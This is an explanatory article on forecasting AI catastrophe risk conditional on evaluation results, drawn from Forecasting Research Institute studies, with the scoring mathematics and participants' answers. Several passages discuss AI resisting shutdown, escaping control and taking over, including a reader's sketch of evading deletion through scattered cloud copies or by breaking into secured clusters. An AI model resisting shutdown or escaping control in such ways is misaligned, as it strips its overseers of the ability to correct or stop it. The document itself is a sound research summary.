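# Forecasting loss-of-control risk conditional on hypothetical AI evaluation results

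## What is asked, and of whom

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event, assuming another has happened. In several studies of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), researchers describe a finding that a safety test might produce within a few years, then ask experts and practiced forecasters how it would change their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The two central studies come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which develops forecasting methods and whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. In both, the catastrophe is human extinction or something close to it. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, is a different event that overlaps with this one.

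For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants in the spring of 2023 whether an independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. One participant, given the alias Yael, thought this 31.5% likely. Yael also gave a 22.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 30.5% chance if the evaluator reached that conclusion.

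The distant outcome is the ultimate question, U, and the nearer event is the indicator, or crux, C. Yael's three numbers are therefore P(C), P(U) and P(U|C). A fourth follows from them, because the estimate of U today has to equal the average of the two estimates Yael would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C)

Solving for the last term gives 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this number instead of asking forecasters for it. If a finding would alarm someone, its absence must reassure them somewhat, which is easy to overlook.

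These questions can be read in two ways. A respondent might estimate the effect of the event itself, all else equal, or might treat the event as evidence about the whole state of the world in 2030. For example, strict regulation might lower the risk, but a government that has passed it may well have seen something frightening first. Based on participants' written explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most took the second reading. A higher estimate conditional on C therefore doesn't mean the respondent thinks C itself would raise the risk.

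### What the tests measure

Yael's question depends on an autonomy evaluation, which tests what a model can do without human help. An evaluator might give a model a computer and some money, and record whether it manages to rent a server and install a working copy of itself there. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. An evaluator might let a model discover that its operators plan to shut it down, and count how often it obstructs them. A model can get a worrying result on one kind of test and a harmless result on the other. To escape human control on its own, a model needs both the ability and the tendency, but a capable model without the tendency could still escape if a person with a harmful purpose directed it to.

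Both kinds of test produce a frequency under test conditions, such as success on seven tasks out of ten or obstruction in three runs out of a hundred. To turn that into a probability of catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster has to judge whether the model would behave the same way outside the test, how widely companies would deploy it, whether people would notice and respond, what its successors will be like, and whether any of them could kill nearly everyone. The forecaster can't settle any of these questions from the score, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a base rate.

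The same score also carries different weight with different people. By Bayes' rule,

P(U|C) / P(U) = P(C|U) / P(C)

so a finding raises a person's estimate only if that person thinks it likelier in futures that end in catastrophe than in futures generally. Yael's answers imply a 42% chance of the finding in the catastrophic futures, against 31.5% overall. Someone who expects evaluators to report self-copying models in nearly every future, good or bad, would hardly move.

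### Why researchers ask for conditional forecasts

FRI turned to these questions after a large exercise in ordinary forecasting did little to resolve a disagreement about AI risk. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Hadshar and FRI report in a joint summary that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For 2030 the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a far larger ratio.

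Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few minds changed even among the most active participants, although participants were paid for persuading others. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when any embarrassing result is far off. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range and overestimated how worried other people were.

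The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. Participants who did this well tended to give lower risks, and among the top fifth of superforecasters the median risk of AI extinction fell to 0.088%. This is weak evidence for the lower figure because, as Hadshar points out, superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, and they are a small social group who had spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

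Conditional questions can help identify the source of such a disagreement. Two people might both think that AI able to improve its own code would be a grave danger, and differ only over whether it will exist by 2030. If so, their estimates of U should converge once both suppose that it will. If the estimates stay far apart, they disagree about what the event would mean for U. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, describes the wider approach of asking people many conditional questions about the same ultimate question, then comparing which suppositions change each person's estimate.

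In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) also want questions to be useful to policymakers before the distant outcome arrives. They draw an analogy to climate change, where knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would reduce but not eliminate the uncertainty about how many people will die or lose their homes by 2100.

A survey after the tournament produced a first, rough set of such answers. In it, 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 AI experts estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labor, arrives by 2070. Adding this condition raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, while the difference grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The follow-up survey did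 not define extinction, so the comparison is loose, but different expectations about when such AI will arrive evidently do not explain most of the gap.

### Which catastrophe

Every one of these numbers depends on what counts as U. The tournament asked about AI causing human extinction or reducing the world population below 5,000, and McCaslin and colleagues kept that threshold, with AI as a proximate cause. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that world output stayed under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population under one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

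These criteria are hard to meet. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, writes that even a nuclear war would be very unlikely to push the population below 5,000, because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive. Forecasters in the tournament gave higher probabilities for a less severe threshold. The median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, around four and six times their respective figures for extinction.

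The word "cause" is broad enough here to include misuse. McCaslin and colleagues adopted the tournament's "but for" test, under which AI is responsible if the event would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. If a group used AI to build and release a lethal pathogen, the release would meet that test even if the AI did exactly what its users told it to do. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have had a similarly broad idea of cause, since a side survey in their study lists deliberate human misuse as one route to AI-caused extinction, alongside intentional and accidental extinction by an AI.

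Some invented cases show where the definitions part company with loss of control and with each other.

| Case, beginning before 2100 | Loss of control? | Population below 5,000? | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use an obedient AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone | No | Yes | Probably |
| An AI that nobody can stop kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Such an AI leaves 4,000 survivors, whose descendants repopulate the planet | Yes | Yes | No |
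| Such an AI leaves 500,000 people, and numbers stay under a million for a million years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Such an AI kills half of humanity before people regain control | Yes, for a time | No | No |
| AI systems take power for good against human wishes, and billions live on under them | Yes | No | No |

The last case is what many people mean by an AI takeover, and it falls outside both definitions. At least one participant in the 2023 study distinguished takeover from existential catastrophe, and explained a lower estimate of catastrophe as a shift of probability toward "takeover". Rosenberg and colleagues separately asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which is closer to loss of control, but some participants did not consider that outcome necessarily bad. An estimate of U is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of losing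 control, because U includes some misuse and excludes every takeover that leaves enough people alive.

### Informative indicators and red flags

Rosenberg and colleagues reserve "crux" for questions that are informative in expectation, weighting the size of each possible change in a person's estimate of U by its probability. They call an event a red flag if it would greatly raise that estimate, however unlikely the event is, and a green flag if it would greatly lower it. People who discuss AI risk often use "crux" more broadly, for any event that would change their minds dramatically.

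Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1%. One possible finding has a 0.1% chance of occurring and would raise that to 10%. Another has a 30% chance and would raise it only to 2%. The first is the red flag. But it will almost certainly not occur, and its absence would take the forecaster from 1% to 0.99%. The second finding will leave the forecaster at either 2% or about 0.6%. On average it moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, some thirty times as much as the first does. (The studies measure the movement on a logarithmic scale, which alters the figures and keeps the idea.)

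To be consistent, people with low estimates must also consider it improbable that they will see a finding that would multiply their estimate many times over. For example, someone who puts U at 0.1% cannot consistently expect, with more than a 10% chance, to see a finding that would raise the estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.1% to U.

Which kind of event to look for depends on the purpose. A regulator deciding what should trigger an emergency response needs red flags, including unlikely ones. A researcher with a limited budget for forecasting questions does better with indicators that will probably be informative whatever the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues favored the second kind in their interviews by asking for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event had already happened, so unlikely red flags had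 little chance of being included.

### Who answers

For their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The skeptical group was eleven tournament participants (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and were known for good explanations and a collaborative manner. The concerned group was eleven people whom the researchers expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first of them, and a wider search added AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The researchers deliberately left out people with views in the middle of the range, where the tournament's median AI expert fell.

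In the first of two stages, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, to collect possible indicators. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They wanted people with both high and low estimates of risk, and both short and long timelines for powerful AI. But they found their experts through recommendations from funders and acquaintances, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. To offset this, they included three superforecasters with lower estimates. They say they do not expect the sample to represent AI experts.

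In the second stage, 19 raters judged the questions. Eight were superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 study and put the probability of extinction below 1%. The other eleven were concerned experts from that study's list of candidates. The two projects share a funder, several authors and many of the same respondents, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

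The selection also ties participants' opinions to their occupations. Nearly all the skeptics are superforecasters and the concerned participants are specialists, so when the groups answer differently, McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is prior views of the risk, professional training or forecasting skill. It is also unclear how far ahead superforecasters can forecast well. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question stayed open for 214 days in one of the projects that built the superforecasters' reputation.

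## How the answers are scored

Each participant's scores are calculated from their P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, P(U), and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, P(C). If AI does this, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, P(U|C).

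### If the finding never comes

Alice's numbers go into the same equation as Yael's:

0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × P(U|not C)

The first product is 0.098. That leaves 0.102 for the futures without the finding, and dividing by their probability, 0.65, gives 15.7%. Rearranging the general equation shows how much the finding's absence must reassure her:

P(U) − P(U|not C) = [P(U|C) − P(U)] × P(C) / (1 − P(C))

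Alice's risk estimate would rise by 8 percentage points if the finding appeared and fall by 4.3 if it didn't. If she gave the finding a 1% chance, its absence would lower her estimate by only 0.08 points. At a 50% chance, the rise and the fall would be equal. So a forecaster who thinks a finding is likely, and would raise their risk estimate a lot if it appeared, must also lower it a lot if it doesn't appear to be consistent.

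The relief would probably come gradually, because a finding can arrive on a single day, while evidence of its absence accumulates until the deadline. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write informative questions about events traded on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. About 64% of the models' questions resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline, and prices often moved little at that point.

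Researchers can also ask for P(U|not C) directly. *voivod*, FRI's software package for scoring questions, has one function for respondents who gave three numbers and another for those who gave all four. When respondents give all four, their answers can contradict each other. For example, if Alice said she would stay at 20% without the finding, her answers would imply a P(U) of 22.8%, not the 20% she gave.

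### The coherence bound

Since P(U|not C) can't be negative, P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U). Therefore

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

If Alice thinks a finding is 35% likely, she cannot consistently raise her estimate above 57% in response to it. By the same bound, someone whose estimate is 0.1%, and who would move to 1% after a finding, can consider that finding at most 10% likely. At exactly 10%, the finding would have to occur in every future that ends in catastrophe, and its absence would lower the estimate to zero. McCaslin and colleagues give the more extreme case of a person whose estimate is one in a million. He must believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises it to 0.1%.

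Their survey checked each answer against this bound and prompted respondents to revise any that broke it. If answers were still inconsistent at the end, the researchers asked for corrections. But the check only catches impossible answers. Suppose a respondent puts the overall risk at 0.1%, the chance of a finding at 9.9%, and the risk given that finding at 1%. These answers pass, but they imply that the finding's absence would cut the risk estimate ninetyfold, to about 0.001%. Few people would endorse that if they saw it written out.

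### Value of information

To score a question, the studies measure how far each possible answer would move the estimate, then average the two movements using the respondent's own P(C). Their measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no event, a move from an old estimate p to a new estimate q has the value

KL(q‖p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

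The measure is easier to understand as a gain in forecasting accuracy. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Suppose Alice raises her probability of catastrophe from 20% to 28% when the finding arrives. If a catastrophe happens, her new estimate will outscore the old one by log(0.28/0.20), or 0.146 with base-10 logarithms. If it doesn't, the new estimate will score 0.046 lower. Weighting these outcomes by her new probabilities, 28% and 72%, gives an expected gain of 0.00797. If the finding doesn't arrive and she moves to 15.7%, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 0.00267.

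*Value of information* (VOI) is the weighted average of the two:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

For Alice this is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045, the figure that Rosenberg and colleagues report, so their results should be read in base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would give 0.0104, and base 2, which Dai and colleagues use, would give 0.0150.

The choice of KL divergence depends on the choice of scoring rule. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) credits the statistician José Bernardo with showing that KL is the only divergence consistent with the log score.

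A frightening finding has no value of information (VOI) if it would not change the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the 2023 study, includes the example of Eve, who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate would be 3% with or without the attack, so the question has a VOI of zero for her.

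VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat this equality as holding for a positive answer alone, but Dai and colleagues show that it holds only on average over both answers. A positive answer can be informative even if it makes a forecaster less certain. For example, it would move Alice closer to 50%, raising her entropy from 0.217 to 0.258, while a negative answer would lower it to 0.189. The weighted average of the two changes is a fall of 0.0045, which equals her VOI.

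### Likely findings and dramatic ones

The table keeps Alice's P(U) at 20% and varies the other answers. Its last column gives VOI as a share of the most she could learn.

| P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 1.3% | 0.0278 | 12.8% |
| 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 0.0045 | 2.08% |
| 10% | 28% | 19.1% | 0.0009 | 0.41% |
| 1% | 28% | 19.9% | 0.0001 | 0.04% |
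| 2% | 80% | 18.8% | 0.0074 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 19.9% | 0.0004 | 0.17% |

A finding that would raise Alice's probability to 80% is worth less than a tenth as much as her original question if she gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. In the top row, the finding is likely, and most of the value comes from the chance that it doesn't appear, which would nearly eliminate her concern.

The table also shows that improbable findings don't always score low. A finding with a 2% chance of occurring that would raise P(U) to 80% scores higher than Alice's original question, because KL divergence gives large changes extra weight. If the measure were the average change in percentage points, the original question would score higher, at 5.6 points against 2.4. Dai and colleagues note that measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently. Relative risk, P(U|C)/P(U), does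 not depend on P(C). It is 4 for both findings that lead to 80%, although one has twenty times the VOI of the other.

### Percent of maximum

A person who is nearly certain to begin with has little left to learn. The best possible question would reveal whether U happens, and its VOI is the entropy of U:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

At 20%, the maximum VOI is 0.2173. *Percent of maximum* (POM) VOI is the actual VOI divided by this maximum, so the base of the logarithm cancels out. For Alice, it is 0.0045/0.2173, or 2.08%, which again matches the published figure.

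For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise that estimate to 3.37%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would fall to 0.41%. A question about this event would score about 9.5% of the maximum, roughly the same as the median skeptic's own best question.

Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because many forecasters were revising very low probabilities, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms alone don't produce that ordering, since the KL divergence for the change from 15% to 18% is 0.0015, almost nine times that for the change from 0.1% to 0.2%. The order reverses only after division by the maximum, which gives 0.8% for the change from 15% to 18% and 4.9% for the change from 0.1% to 0.2%.

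McCaslin and colleagues prefer POM partly because, they write, it does not penalize respondents with a low P(U), but it removes only most of the penalty. For example, a skeptic might put P(U) at 0.1%, give the finding the same 35% chance as Alice, and make the same proportional change in response to it, to 0.14%. The skeptic's VOI would be about 250 times smaller than Alice's, but the skeptic's maximum VOI would be only 63 times smaller, so the skeptic's POM would be 0.52%, a quarter of Alice's. People with very low estimates therefore have to report larger proportional changes to reach the same POM.

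Researchers compute these scores for each person before combining them. Rosenberg and colleagues report medians, while McCaslin and colleagues report means, which a single extreme respondent can dominate. A group's combined probability estimates need not obey the equations above. For example, one question in the 2023 study asked whether technologies capable of causing human extinction would be in prospect by 2030. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.75% if they would be and 0.19% if they would not, but their overall median was 0.12%. One person could not consistently give all three answers, because an overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones. The three medians can be inconsistent because each may come from a different person.

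### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person's uncertainty. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much of a disagreement between two people a question would remove. The disagreement between estimates a and b is the sum of what each person would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

VOD is the disagreement about U today minus the expected disagreement after the answer to C:

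VOD = D today − [P\*(C) × D if C + (1 − P\*(C)) × D if not C]

Two people who disagree about U often disagree about C too, so P\*(C) is a compromise whose odds are the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). A positive VOD means that, under this compromise, the two are expected to move closer together, and a negative VOD means they are expected to move further apart. POM VOD is VOD divided by their current disagreement.

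In an example by Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried forecaster is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with or without it. An unworried forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it arrives, 0.4% if it doesn't, and 1% overall. Their disagreement today is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The two outcomes are weighted by the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, 99-to-1 and 1-to-99, which is even odds. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.77 and the VOD about 0.52, so the question would be expected to remove about 40% of the disagreement. Yet its VOI for the worried forecaster is zero, because the answer would tell them nothing about U.

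Neither forecaster thinks the odds are even, however. Using the worried forecaster's probability, VOD is about 1.27, which is nearly the whole disagreement. Using the unworried forecaster's, it is about −0.23, because that person is almost sure that AGI won't arrive and that the gap will widen. So even the sign of a VOD can depend on the probability chosen as a compromise.

The score is more robust when people differ over whether an event will happen but agree on what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They would end up close together whatever the answer, and POM VOD is 99.3%. Real questions scored far lower. The one about autonomous replication removed about 5% of the median pair's disagreement.

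A related calculation estimates how much one group expects the other to learn by combining one group's KL terms with the other group's P(C). Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when this estimate differs greatly from the ordinary VOI, the two groups have grounds for a bet, because one expects the other to be more surprised than the other expects to be.

### Decisions and accuracy

In decision theory, "value of information" usually has a different meaning. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes it as a framework for estimating how much further information about uncertain quantities is worth to someone using a model. The software it describes, *voi* (Jackson and Heath), starts from a model of a decision and can also compute the net benefit of collecting data. Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense.

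Suppose a regulator shares Alice's estimates, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and halting AI development would remove the risk but mean a loss of 25 units. At a 20% risk, the regulator lets development continue because the expected loss of 20 units is less than the loss from a halt. The finding raises the expected loss to 28 units, so the regulator halts development, which reduces the expected loss by 3. Since the finding has a 35% chance, the answer is worth about 1 unit in advance. If a halt meant a loss of 30 units, the regulator would never choose one and the answer would be worth nothing, but the POM VOI would still be 2.08%.

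One skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should draw the same policy response as a 25% chance. For someone with this view, a question could have a very high VOI even though its answer would not change which policy they support.

VOI also takes the respondent's probabilities as given, so a person with consistent but mistaken beliefs can get a high score. Suppose Alice's 20% is right but the finding has no bearing on catastrophe. Moving to 28% or 15.7% would then lower her log score by 0.0044 on average, almost exactly as much as she expected to gain. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* shows that, in general, the available information limits how much the expected log score can improve, and forecasters fall short of that limit by the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and their own.

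Researchers also can't check the VOI of a single question by waiting for the answer. They would see how the estimate changed after that answer, but not how it would have changed after the other one, and they still wouldn't know the true P(C). Dai and colleagues therefore report only averages for each language model, over 293 questions with market prices. Their method relies on the principle behind Alice's 15.7%, that today's estimate should equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Market prices fit this principle closely. Across 2,088 cases, the average price after an answer was within one percentage point of the average price before it, at every level of probability. But these were liquid markets on events that resolved within months, so the result doesn't show that individuals' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 also fit the principle.

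All of these scores also require a single number for U. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability is not always the best tool for it. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on up to three others. One can be 1/6 confident that a star will come up, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. One person interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues similarly gave a range, putting the chance of extinction between 0.1% and 50%. The maximum VOI is 0.0034 at the bottom of that range and 0.301 at the top, so the same VOI could represent a large share of this person's uncertainty or almost none of it.

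## An evaluator finds autonomous replication: the 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would bring their views closer, often with a neutral moderator who makes sure each side describes the other's view fairly. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one with their two groups of eleven from April 1 to May 31, 2023. By their measures, the best question for narrowing the gap between the groups was the one Yael answered, about whether an evaluator will conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

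### Eight weeks of discussion

The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics spent longer partly because they had more preparation to do. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. They also chose to spend more time on their forecasts.

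Participants held most of their discussion on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions. Every two weeks, the researchers picked about eleven, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked participants to spend no more than ten minutes on each. This produced 33 short questions. Four more questions, some of them expanded from short ones, had fuller criteria and took about an hour each to answer. For every question, participants gave P(C) and P(U|C). The researchers discarded thirteen answers, 2% of the total, as incoherent.

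After the 2022 tournament failed to produce agreement, some readers suspected that the two sides had not understood each other. To test this, the researchers ended the 2023 project by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The groups' lists were similar. For example, both said the skeptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics, when summarizing the concerned side, left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. Repeating an argument is also a fairly easy test of understanding. Still, after this much contact, ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain most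 of the disagreement.

### Estimates before and after

| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but only partly because of the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy, as governments and the public were starting to respond to AI in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Among the skeptics, the median rose, but the mean fell because the two people with the highest estimates lowered them.

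One skeptic's revision shows how the forecasts people expect to make later constrain their current ones. The skeptic began at 0.000001%, and remarked on a call that there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upward. To be consistent, a forecaster who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now. The skeptic realized that the forecast might be too low, multiplied it by ten, and later raised it again to 0.0001%.

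In a side survey, the concerned group's median probability that a powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, against 0.02% for the skeptics. For extinction that neither humans nor AI systems intended, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. They were much closer for extinction through deliberate human misuse, at 0.5% and 0.03%. So most of the disagreement is about what AI systems might do without human direction, which is where existential catastrophe overlaps most with loss of control.

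Both groups thought powerful AI would probably be built. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the skeptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities (30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned) that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group expected these outcomes mainly before 2100, while the skeptics placed most of the probability later. A finding in 2030 might therefore raise a skeptic's estimate of risk in the 23rd century but have little effect on their estimate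 for 2100.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. The commenter largely shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. A lower threshold does reduce the gap between the groups. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, a ratio of 32 instead of the original 250. That is still a large disagreement, and it can't be about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

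### What the evaluator would have to conclude

ARC Evals, now METR, tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. In the one-hour version of the question, participants estimated the chance that ARC Evals "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art models have three abilities, which the criteria define as follows:

First, the models can "create detailed and executable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention". Second, they can "independently gather or obtain" the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and copy themselves. Third, they can "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" while operating outside a controlled environment.

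An evaluator would have to demonstrate these abilities in the real world or in a close simulation, and would apply its own standard of what counts as effective. If evaluators disagreed, a panel of experts would try to determine what most of the evaluators believed. Another panel, drawn from Open Philanthropy or a similar group, would decide whether a project's goals were similar enough to those of ARC Evals.

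The definition of replication requires only a workable plan. The definition of evasion doesn't specify who is trying to shut the model down, or how hard. Another LessWrong reader, unsure what would count as evasion, described two systems that might. One keeps copies of itself with several cloud companies, pays them in different ways, and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes an old one. The other breaks into secured private computing clusters and spreads its operation across them. For a frontier model that needs specialized hardware, the reader thought the second would be much harder than anything else in the criteria, and comparable to the work of a team of engineers.

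Participants had the same problem. Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote that the forecast "varies massively" depending on what counts as resisting shutdown. The definition affects both P(C) and P(U|C), since an easier feat is more likely to happen and less alarming if it does. It also affects whether later test results count as meeting the condition.

The ambiguity might even make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't, a point Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report. On hearing that an AI resisted being shut down, someone who already considers AI dangerous may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture one that meets the criteria on a technicality. Their conditional estimates would differ, even though they might respond the same way to the same actual event.

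### What each group answered

The table gives the medians for the one-hour question and for an earlier ten-minute version, which the researchers labeled "Evidence of misalignment".

| Median answer | Skeptics, one hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour | Concerned, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(C): evaluator reaches the conclusion | 1% | 1% | 25% | 40% |
| P(U\|C): catastrophe if so | 1.00% | 0.25% | 25% | 20% |
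| P(U\|not C): catastrophe if not | 0.10% | 0.15% | 22.78% | 12% |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 0.90% | 0.05% | 1.35% | 1.74% |

In the one-hour version, the finding would raise the median skeptical estimate from 0.10% to 1%, a relative risk of ten. The median concerned estimate would stay at 25%. It is only partly right to call the finding a red flag for the skeptics and irrelevant to the concerned group.

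The skeptics' reasons fit their general attitude to evidence. Most of them distrusted predictions that depend on several theoretical steps, and one, Gus, objected to risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". An evaluator's finding would be a demonstration. It would also mean that AI systems had become more dangerous by 2030 than the skeptics expected, which they thought so improbable that it could surprise them a lot.

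Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the source of this difference in attitude. One suggested that the concerned group needs long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with precedent, while skeptics can point to the precedent. Another thought this was probably true but didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. An evaluation result is useful because a skeptic could learn from it without first accepting the theory.

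James was the only skeptic to say that these abilities probably wouldn't be dangerous. He noted that a model might have them in a very weak form, or have them without ever using them outside a test. The criteria don't require the model to harm anyone or be able to improve itself. He also expected a positive finding to make people work harder on safeguards.

The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Xander, who started from 35%, would add 10 percentage points because the finding would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators were working well enough to catch such behavior by 2030. Others expected a policy response, or thought that surviving the demonstration would suggest people can contain dangerous systems during testing. Some reasoned that if an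 evaluator can detect these abilities, the model may be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Riley expected both faster timelines and better policy, and didn't know which effect would be larger. Yael thought the finding was probably a moderately bad sign, but admitted to being "really confused".

These answers make sense because the condition is an evaluator's conclusion, not the ability itself. Models might have all three abilities in 2030 without anyone testing them well enough to find out. For people who already expect dangerous models, a positive finding is bad news because the models have arrived early, but good news because someone is testing for them.

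### Why the medians mislead

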